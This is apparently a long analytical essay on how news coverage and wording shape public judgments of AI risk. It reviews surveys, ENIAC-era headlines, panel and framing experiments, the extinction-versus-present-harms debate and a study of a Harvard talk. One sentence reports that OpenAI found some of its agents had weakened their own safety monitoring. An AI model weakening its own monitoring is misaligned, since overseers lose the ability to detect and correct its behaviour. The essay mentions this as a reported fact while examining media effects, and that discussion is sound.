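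One survey differs greatly from the rest. The AI governance nonprofit Fathom found 40% of Americans excited, 23% concerned and 35% both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of its respondents used AI at least weekly, so the sample may have overrepresented enthusiasts. Differences like these help explain why GovAI's review of earlier research, *What does the public think about AI?*, found mixed evidence on whether people are more positive or negative.

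### Comparing the public with experts

Judgments about risk have no known correct answers to check them against, so researchers sometimes use experts' views as a substitute. Pew did this in 2024, when it surveyed 1,013 AI experts whom it found through AI conferences. Of these experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public that year, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

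The difference between experts' and the public's answers to Pew's question doesn't show that the public is too worried because it doesn't understand AI. People who expect AI to go badly are less likely to make a career of building it, and those who do build it have jobs and often shares that depend on its success. Pew's question was also about daily life, and an expert who is excited about that use of AI may still see a real chance of catastrophe.

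Another difficulty is that experts disagree. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the probability that an AI system would have subjective experience by 2034, researchers gave an average of 34% and the public 36%. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 32 points, so the two averages differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.07). A member of the public who answered 5% or 65% would still have been within one standard deviation of the researchers' average.

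Working in technology doesn't seem to change people's concern about human extinction much either. YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, against 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to be unconcerned, at 51% against 45%, because fewer of them were undecided. Experience in the industry may have given people firmer opinions without making them more or less concerned overall.

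### Do people who get the facts wrong worry more?

If press errors have frightened the public, people with false beliefs about AI should be more worried than people who know better, and if the errors have made the public complacent, they should be less worried. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) describes familiarity with AI and negative feeling about it rising across the country at the same time. Its headline seems to favour the second possibility, but the people who became more familiar with AI need not be the ones who came to dislike it, and someone can become familiar with chatbots without learning how they work.

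Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future. But rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including how much their citizens think they have to lose. Daily use is also a poor measure of knowledge. In the Searchlight poll, 49% of users knew what a hallucination was, compared with 52% of people who never used chatbots, a difference too small to be meaningful.

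The false belief that chatbots get their answers from a database could make people too relaxed about two kinds of risk. Mishra fears that people who believe this will trust chatbots too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. They may also find it hard to take warnings about rogue AI seriously, since databases don't have goals. Yet Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21% of Americans trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. Even if all of that 21% held the database belief, more than half of the 45% who hold it would not trust AI that often.

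*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* concludes that support for AI depends on cultural meanings, ethics and people's relationships with institutions as well as on knowledge. That makes a strong link between false beliefs and worry less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. A proper test would compare the worries of people who got the facts right with those of people who got them wrong, within a single survey. It would also have to allow for education, because graduates were more likely to answer the Searchlight questions correctly and may worry about different things. The Searchlight poll covered attitudes as well as knowledge, and its data are public, so a researcher could check whether people who hold the false belief about the database are calmer about AI than people with similar schooling who don't.

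## Linking coverage to beliefs outside the laboratory

Even if the Searchlight data showed that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database are calmer about AI than other people, researchers still wouldn't know where those people got the idea. People aren't randomly assigned the news they read, so researchers who say that coverage caused a belief have to show that the coverage came first, that people who saw less of it were less likely to adopt the belief, and that nothing else explains the difference.

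Suppose a town's newspaper runs a series on a rogue program in May, and by July the share of residents worried about AI has risen by eight percentage points. In a similar town without the series, it has risen by six. This comparison suggests that the series caused about two points of the rise. But if a factory in the first town also replaced its clerks with software in June, that could explain some or all of the two-point difference.

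### The "electronic brain" of 1946

The oldest case is ENIAC, which the US War Department showed to reporters in Philadelphia on 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks announced that the machine would add 5,000 numbers, then pressed a button. It finished before the reporters had looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, when the shell would have taken 30 seconds to land. A person with a desk calculator needed about three days for the same calculation.

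Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and analysed their headlines, on the grounds that many people read little else. Five images kept recurring:

| Image | Headline | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology" | New York World-Telegram |
| Robot | "Robot to Yield Weather Data" | Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Human | "Mechanical Quiz Kid" | Pathfinder |
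| Calculator | "5000 Problems A Second Easy for Calculator" | Washington Post |
| Computer | "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" | New York Times |

Martin did not report how many headlines used each image. She reprinted 36 as examples, and the largest group, 11 headlines, described ENIAC as a calculator or computer, though she thought even these raised expectations and fears. The articles came from the files of a later court case, which included the papers of ENIAC's co-inventor John Mauchly. Martin assumed they were representative, but people who save clippings may prefer the striking ones.

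ENIAC's builders objected from the start. The War Department cautioned that the machine did not replace creative human thinking, and the New York Journal-American printed the caution under a headline that called ENIAC a "Robot Brain". Mauchly made the same point to the Baltimore Sun. When a high school student asked about doing algebra on a computer, Mauchly replied that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, and that a person must first work out which arithmetic it should do. J. Presper Eckert, the other inventor, said that all the components had been available for ten years or more.

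The British physicist Douglas Hartree had tested ENIAC and described it in *Nature* as an "electronic calculating machine". On 1 November 1946, the Times of London ran an article about it headlined "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained, and a week later the paper printed his letter under a headline that called the phrase "a misleading term". By then a British government department had issued a press release calling its own planned computer a "New Automatic Brain", so the newspapers were not solely at fault. According to Martin, such images continued into the early 1960s.

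The objections therefore did not change the headlines, and nobody recorded whether they changed the minds of people who read them. They were also about a particular machine. Hartree was right that ENIAC was no substitute for thought, but a reader who took that as a permanent truth about computers would have been misled.

### What the later surveys can prove

Martin's evidence about the public comes from surveys conducted in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991. She writes that a significant number of people in each survey still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines", but she gives no percentages.

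Robert Lee, who conducted the 1963 survey and published it in 1970, found two dimensions in people's attitudes, each a group of statements that people tended to accept or reject together. One group described the computer as a beneficial tool, and the other described it as something more independent that could think like a human being and had no limit to what it could do. A person could hold both views, for example by admiring a computer that ran the payroll and also finding it uncanny.

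Only some of the statements in the second group were factual claims. People who agreed in 1963 that a machine could think like a human being were mistaken, but those who agreed that computers "stagger your imagination" were expressing a reasonable feeling. Another statement described "electronic brain machines" as strange and frightening. Because the questionnaire used the same phrase as the headlines, its wording accounts for part of the resemblance between the headlines and the public's answers.

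The four surveys don't form a consistent series either. Perry Morrison surveyed Australian students in 1981, and the strongest pattern in their answers was fear that computers would take jobs and dehumanise life. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* reported much more positive attitudes among 843 people in the United States and Germany, surveyed in 1975 for a computing magazine. About 85% agreed that computers would improve education, and respondents did not feel particularly threatened. But a third of them had training or experience in computing, so they were not typical of the public.

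The headlines came first, which is consistent with a press effect. But no survey had asked people about such machines before February 1946, so the 1963 answers have no baseline. None of the surveys measured what people had read, and other influences could have shaped their opinions over those 17 years.

Martin notes that the photographs of ENIAC resembled *Metropolis*, Fritz Lang's 1927 film of people serving a giant machine. Manufacturers also encouraged awe. IBM's president had insisted on a steel case with blinking lights for an earlier computer, the Mark I, to make it look futuristic. Martin also cites research that found computer advertising affected how people understood the machines.

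People also met computers at work. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by the historian Charles Yood, who traced the fears of the 1950s to "lots of little things". Before buying a computer, a company would send in efficiency experts to ask clerks what they did all day, and the clerks concluded that their jobs were at risk. A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that only nine of 2,800 affected employees were laid off. Yood thinks that figure understates the effect on jobs, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

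These rival causes aren't entirely separate from the press. Yood found a cartoon in which a boss tells an employee to stop thinking because the firm has "an electronic brain for that", and the cartoonist may well have got the phrase from a newspaper. Yood also blames the "giant brain" image for much of computers' slow progress in business. Martin suggests that the image delayed acceptance of computers at work, but also that excitement about ENIAC helped computers spread. Both effects are possible, but this makes the theory difficult to test, because it could explain either slow or rapid adoption.

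In 1946, some newspapers called ENIAC a brain and others called it a calculator. A pollster could have compared the two groups of readers by interviewing them before and after the announcement. Without such a comparison, the ENIAC case makes a press effect plausible but leaves its size unknown.

### Worried people and worrying news

Modern researchers do ask people about their media use. Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that those who got more information about AI from the media supported it more strongly, while getting information from conversations was not significantly linked to support. *The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025) found that Californians who followed technology news, political news or channels like Fox News, or who watched a lot of science fiction, tended to support AI in agriculture more. *In AI We Trust* (2025) reports that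 the link between media diet and trust in those who manage AI differs between liberals and conservatives.

If anything, the first two results are evidence against a press-driven panic. But each survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the news affected people's beliefs or their beliefs led them to the news.

Suppose that 50 of 100 people are worried about AI and 50 are calm, and that news coverage changes nobody's mind. Worried people are more interested in the subject, so 30 of them follow AI news, compared with 15 of the calm ones. In a survey, 67% of those who follow the news would be worried (30 of 45), compared with 36% of those who don't (20 of 55), so the news would appear to have made people worried.

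A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can help show whether news coverage causes worry or worry leads people to read more coverage. If coverage causes worry, then among people who were calm in January, those who followed the news should be more likely to be worried by June. If only the reverse is true, that difference will not appear, but people who were worried in January will be reading more by June.

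The second pattern does occur. *Dynamics of perceived threat and media exposure during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed 3,189 people, mostly North Americans, monthly from June 2020 to January 2021. When people felt more threatened than they usually did, they tended to consume more media coverage the next month. Unusually heavy media use did not predict feeling more threatened the next month. It did predict thinking about the virus more often, which in turn predicted feeling more threatened, so the media may still have had an indirect effect.

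This method compares people with their own usual level, which removes the influence of anything about them that stays the same, such as temperament or schooling. It can't remove the influence of events that affect both reading and worry at once, such as a local outbreak. Reading and worry can also influence each other. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* followed 1,294 people during France's 2022 election and found that trusting a news outlet led people to use it more, and that the media also had an effect of their own.

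### Panels on AI

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They first asked what came to mind when people thought of AI. About 13% mentioned a danger, such as surveillance or lost jobs, and 9% mentioned progress. Of the 114 news stories they coded from the same months, 55% mentioned progress and 33% mentioned danger. The public evidently got some of its ideas elsewhere, and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only about 3% mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

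Between the two interviews, people who followed technology news almost every day became slightly more supportive of AI than people who rarely followed it. The gap was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, after Brewer and colleagues adjusted for people's attitudes in March, their politics, education and several other traits. Favourable coverage could explain this, but so could technology enthusiasts warming to AI for other reasons. The survey also asked about technology news in general, not about coverage of AI.

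Watching science fiction was not associated with support for AI by itself. Support rose with viewing among people who also followed technology news, but fell with viewing among people who often talked about technology with others. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films give people more to talk about than friendly ones. These combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes, so they are weak evidence for any theory about how films like *The Terminator* affect public opinion.

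*Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* reports a national two-wave survey of 5,110 people. Those who used social media more later saw algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars as fairer and less threatening, and therefore viewed them more positively.

The closest modern test of the press is a Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), which followed a panel through ChatGPT's first year and collected 2,056 news articles that mentioned ChatGPT between January and October 2023. Panel members reported how many days a week they read each of 17 newspapers and news sites. The researchers multiplied those answers by the number of ChatGPT articles each outlet had published in the four weeks before each survey, to estimate roughly how much coverage each person had seen. A program also rated whether the sentences about ChatGPT were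 positive or negative, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human coder's (alpha = 0.78).

Coverage did seem to make more people aware of ChatGPT. The share of the panel who had heard of it rose from 56% early in the year to 88% by autumn. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

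But neither the tone nor the strength of the coverage people saw significantly affected whether they expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse, or how much influence they expected it to have. The estimates are consistent only with small effects, up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is close to Cohen's observation that the press is better at telling people what to think about than what to think.

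There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Habitual reading is a crude measure of which articles someone saw, and crude measures tend to hide real effects. The final survey had only 750 usable respondents, down from 1,212. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT also fell over the year, so there was no panic to study, and Dubèl and colleagues concede that their data may not suit a test of whether the media create panics. They didn't check the articles for accuracy, so their findings concern the amount and tone of coverage, and false stories might have different effects.

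### Before and after an event

Another approach is to survey the public before and after a big event. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions that affect people rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Over the same period, AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled.

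Media coverage may not explain why people became warier of AI after ChatGPT's launch. The launch also gave people a chatbot to try, put AI on the agenda at work and prompted a surge of activity in the Swiss parliament, any of which could have made them warier. Baumann and colleagues did not measure what each person had read. Acceptance also fell significantly in only four of the seven situations they asked about, which suggests that people were doing more than absorbing a general mood.

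Switzerland offers a possible comparison, because people in its German, French and Italian regions mostly read different newspapers. Baumann and colleagues found that attitudes in these regions drifted further apart after the boom. If acceptance turned out to have fallen most where coverage was most alarming, that would be stronger evidence that the press influenced attitudes, though the regions also differ in many other ways.

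Surveys that sample different people each time can't show who changed their mind. *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024) describes one such survey, in which Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University compared random samples of Americans from 2021 and 2023 and found that attitudes had shifted. These surveys can still limit how large an effect might be. For example, Pew's figure for concern about AI was no higher in June 2026, four months after the Moltbook stories, than in August 2023. If those stories frightened people, the effect was too small or too brief to show up in Pew's figure, or something reassuring offset it.

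Surveying people shortly before and after an event leaves fewer other explanations for a change in their beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on AI existential risk, which also included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if AI develops unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, and people who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more. Little else could have changed the audience's estimates that evening. But these people had chosen to attend a talk on AI catastrophe, they answered while it was fresh in their minds, and they heard an extended argument, which is very different from glancing at a headline.

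## Testing whether exaggerated milestones and alarming stories change risk judgments

A story about AI can change a reader's risk judgment because it is alarming or because it is false. Many stories are only one of these, though critics of AI news often treat the two as the same. OpenAI's report that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring was alarming but true, while Kevin Weil's cheerful post falsely credited GPT-5 with ten new solutions to Erdős problems. Unlike readers who learned something from OpenAI's report and became more worried, readers who became more worried after Weil's post were reacting to an event that never happened.

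An experiment can show that alarming stories worry people without showing whether inaccuracy adds to that worry. To test the effect of inaccuracy, researchers would have to change whether a story is true and keep everything else the same.

### The experiment that would settle the question

Weil's post would make good material because Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, has explained what GPT-5 did. Researchers would write two versions of a short news item. In the accurate one, GPT-5 finds published papers that had already solved ten problems listed as open. In the inflated one, GPT-5 solves the ten problems itself. Every other sentence would be the same. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers would rate how exciting and how worrying each version sounded, and the researchers would revise them until the ratings were similar. This could take a while, because solving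 a problem tends to sound more exciting than finding an existing solution.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to read the accurate version, the inflated version or an unrelated article. Another group could read a version that understates the result, such as one claiming that GPT-5 found only papers Bloom already knew. Everyone would answer the same questions about how capable AI is, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and whether GPT-5 worked out the solutions itself. They would answer right after reading and again about a month later. The last question would show whether readers of the inflated version took in the false claim. If hardly any did, an unchanged risk judgment would show only that they had skimmed the article.

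To compare the effect of a false claim with the effect of alarm, the researchers would also need a calm and an alarming wording of each version. Suppose that people then rated the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100 and gave these invented averages:

| | Calm wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate achievement | 30 | 36 |
| Inflated achievement | 32 | 38 |

Here the inflated achievement adds 2 points and the alarming wording adds 6. A study that compared only a story with both features to one with neither would find an 8-point difference and might attribute all of it to the false claim, although correcting that claim would lower the average by only 2 points.

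Detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,600 readers in each group, four times as many as an effect of 0.2. If a quarter of them skipped the second survey, the researchers would have to start with about 2,100 per group. They would also have to leave some readers believing something false for a month, because correcting them after the first survey would affect their answers to the second.

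No published experiment appears to have done all this. Several have done part of it.

### Experiments on hype, forecasts and real abilities

*The hype effect* comes closest to testing this, because it varied how strongly news reports exaggerated. The researchers showed 622 Americans one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or finance. The segments had no hype, a little or a lot, described good or bad outcomes, and came from different kinds of source. But the study was designed to test whether hype damages trust, so the researchers asked viewers how credible they found the scientists, the journalists and the source, and how anxious they felt. The amount of hype had little direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Anxious viewers rated every kind of source as less credible, though people who distrust the news may also be more likely to feel anxious about it.

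The study measured viewers' anxiety after a video, which is different from their judgment of risk. Each segment had about 62 viewers, so a comparison of any two segments would reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger. The study also defined hype as a rhetorical style, so a segment with a lot of hype didn't necessarily contain a false claim.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no forecast. Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs than later ones. Taken together, however, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology.

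UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast by itself caused a statistically significant rise in worry about job loss, and that Menon and Zhang thought people might have found that date more believable. If they are right, an exaggerated claim could affect readers less than a modest one. But chance can make one result significant and a similar one not, so this doesn't prove that the 2060 forecast had a bigger effect than the 2026 one. The article's title is also an overstatement, since the forecasts did make people somewhat more concerned.

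When the survey took place in March 2024, nobody could say which of the three dates was wrong. The experiment therefore tested the effect of how soon a danger seemed to be coming, not the effect of the forecasts' accuracy.

Anelli and colleagues took a different approach, as described in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). They showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation, and the videos affected the workers' views on some policies. The videos showed something the models could do, so this is evidence that accurate information about AI's abilities can change opinions. Exaggerated videos might have changed opinions more, or the workers might have recognized the exaggeration because they know the job.

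### Encouraging and worrying articles

Framing experiments are more common. They usually give one group an encouraging text about AI and another a worrying one. In an early experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, each text was a single sentence, shown with pictures. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read that it could solve many of the world's problems, 55% among people who read that it could spell the end of humanity, and 58% among people who read neither.

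An experiment in the journal Science Communication used longer texts and found larger effects. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 American adults and gave everyone a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing else. One group also read a 426-word mock news article, headed "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which covered subjects such as diagnosis, policing and personalised lessons. Another read a 405-word article that presented the same subjects as dangers, suggesting, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

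People then rated the effect AI would have on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The encouraging article raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the worrying one lowered it by 0.80. On a separate seven-point question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the encouraging article moved people 0.24 points towards the benefits, and the worrying one moved them 0.67 points towards the risks. The worrying article's effect was two to three times as large as the encouraging one's.

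The comparison with the control group has a flaw. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so the researchers couldn't remove its impatient members in the same way. This may partly explain why the control group had 1,330 members while the other two had 829 and 877. Some of the difference in answers could come from the kind of people who remained. The comparison between the two article groups is more trustworthy because the same rule applied to both.

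A German study suggests that such effects depend on small details of wording. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) adapted a real article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The adapted article stressed either progress or risk, but the chatbot outperformed the doctors in both versions. The researchers also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Each of 862 adults read one version and then answered questions about how they felt and how much they trusted the AI.

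When the article described the chatbot neutrally, the progress version produced more trust than the risk version, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. When the article made the chatbot sound warm or precise, the two versions produced almost the same trust. The researchers suggest that such descriptions reassured people reading about risks and added little for people reading about progress.

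In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about another subject. The article had no significant direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. The risk version made readers more afraid, and more fearful readers trusted the chatbot slightly less.

Many participants may not have read carefully. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of the people in each experiment, so they excluded only those who did it in five or more blocks. Careless answers tend to make real effects look smaller, so the articles may have influenced attentive readers more than these results suggest.

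Battiston and colleagues tested political statements on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how automation and AI would affect the economy, or no statement. Everyone then wrote arguments for or against government action, and a program sorted the answers. The pessimistic statement raised the share who mentioned losing jobs by 12.1 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.9. Even the balanced statement raised it by 5.5 points. These answers show what was on people's minds just after reading, which may differ from what they believed. About two-thirds of the people who read no statement already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

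*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment mainly about wording. One group also read a packet of "Doomsday" articles, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

These framing experiments all measured the effect of reading encouraging or worrying texts. None compared a true version of a claim with a false one. It would usually have been hard to say which version was false, because an article about, say, what AI might do to schools is mostly speculation.

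### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Other critics share the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that extinction stories draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper El País that concentrating on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

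*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) explains why critics think extinction warnings benefit technology companies. In their view, the warnings make a company's product seem powerful and let its executives dominate the debate and appear to welcome regulation, while questions about copyright, privacy and underpaid workers go unanswered. In Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna connected the problem to exaggerated research. They complained that too many AI papers come from companies or from academics with industry funding, and cited a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

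Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the steps in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to the argument, such talk is a distraction because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

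Swoboda and colleagues find the first steps of the argument weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. More money could also fund work on both kinds of risk. Besides executives, many people with no company to protect signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including academics and people from civil society. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the authors aren't neutral in this dispute, but readers can check their reasoning for themselves.

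*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether stories about AI's existential risk make the public less concerned about its present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with its opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

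Participants then rated both kinds of risk. In the first study they rated whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points:

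| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | | +0.25* (1–5 scale); +0.31 (1–10 scale) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18* (1–5 scale) | | +0.12 (1–5 scale); +0.14 (1–10 scale) |
| Impact of present harms | | −0.42 (1–10 scale) | +0.11 (1–10 scale) |
| Likelihood of present harms | | +0.36 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 (1–10 scale) |

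An asterisk marks a change that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose too. Learning about a new way AI could be dangerous may well make the other ways easier to believe.

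One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after adjustment (*p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study did not reproduce this. It found a rise of 0.11, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. The third study wasn't an exact repeat, because participants rated every statement instead of one of each kind, but it was larger.

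In the third study, people in every group rated existential harm as less likely than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing it. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same. That rating is hard to take literally if existential harm means the end of humanity, so the scale may not capture how bad people think a catastrophe would be.

Hoes and Gilardi used alarming headlines but did not sort them by accuracy, so their result, like those of the framing experiments, concerns alarm rather than inaccuracy. Participants also gave their answers just after reading five headlines on one theme, which few newspapers print together. Months of coverage could have a different effect.

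The experiment provides even less evidence about institutions. A person can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, but parliamentary committees and foundations have to divide limited time and money between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether extinction stories affect funding, regulators' attention or whose expertise counts.

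What institutions did in 2023 doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows what they would have done without the extinction headlines. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. It had given the group a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness.

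Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the checklist of eighteen pitfalls, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in public opinion from distraction among groups that lobby for policy, and thought the second kind had not happened either. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

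### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees' average estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, after a Harvard event in March 2026. Attendees picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers calculated the average from the middle of each range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which seems to be the largest shift in any of these studies, but this overstates the change because the median moved up only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

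| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

The Harvard audience was unusual in starting at 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question, though the Harvard question also asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended the talk, so the 89 are about half of those who chose to come, and people whom the talk annoyed may have been less likely to fill in a second form.

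The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also wrote the study with Greg Kestin, who moderated the conversation and put counterarguments to him. Attendees answered anonymously, but some may still have felt that it was polite to give a higher number.

The study also had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers because they were answering the question a second time, or because an hour among worried people made them more worried, rather than because of what the speaker said. If more people had wanted seats than the hall could hold, the organisers could have allocated seats by lottery and surveyed the applicants who missed out at the same two times. No one surveyed the audience again a few weeks later, so the change may have lasted for years or only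 a few days.

The event tested an alarming argument, and nobody yet knows whether its conclusion is true. Someone who moved from 50% to 70% after an hour of arguments and objections may have ended up closer to the truth or further from it. All the groups started with similar estimates, but those who had heard least about the subject shifted most, which suggests that newcomers are the easiest to persuade. If the same is true of news stories, an exaggerated milestone would most affect readers who know little about AI, who are also the least likely to spot the exaggeration.

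## Testing whether describing AI as an agent changes risk judgments

Some critics of AI coverage object mainly to verbs such as "decided", "wanted" and "escaped". These agentic metaphors present an AI system as an actor with aims. The critics also object to anthropomorphic language in general, which attributes human abilities or traits to machines. Shardlow and colleagues found such wording in about a quarter of the sentences in which journalists made claims about AI. To test whether it changes risk judgments, researchers have to vary the wording and keep the facts the same.

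### Why critics object to "decided"

One objection to describing AI with verbs normally used for people is that they make it seem more capable than it is. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga et al., 2024) collects several versions of this argument. A patient who reads that a program "understands" symptoms may trust a wrong diagnosis, and someone who knows a program is good at spotting patterns may assume it is just as good at ethical judgments. Overestimating AI can also frighten people, for example about their jobs. Because it could increase either trust or fear, researchers need to measure both.

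The other objection is that human verbs hide the people responsible. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that responsibility looks less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed the system. People choose the training data, the goal and the score that triggers action. The commentary recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify" and "rank" for software and keep "decide" for people and institutions.

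The sentence "the council told its software to refuse anyone who scored below 40" is more useful to readers than "the algorithm refused her benefit", but it also contains more information. An experiment that compared the two couldn't show whether the verb or the extra information had changed people's minds.

Betty Li Hou and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, the 2026 experiment that also used the "Doomsday" articles. They wrote pairs of sentences with the same content, such as this one about large language models:

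| Human wording | Mechanical wording |
|---|---|
| "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" | "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" |

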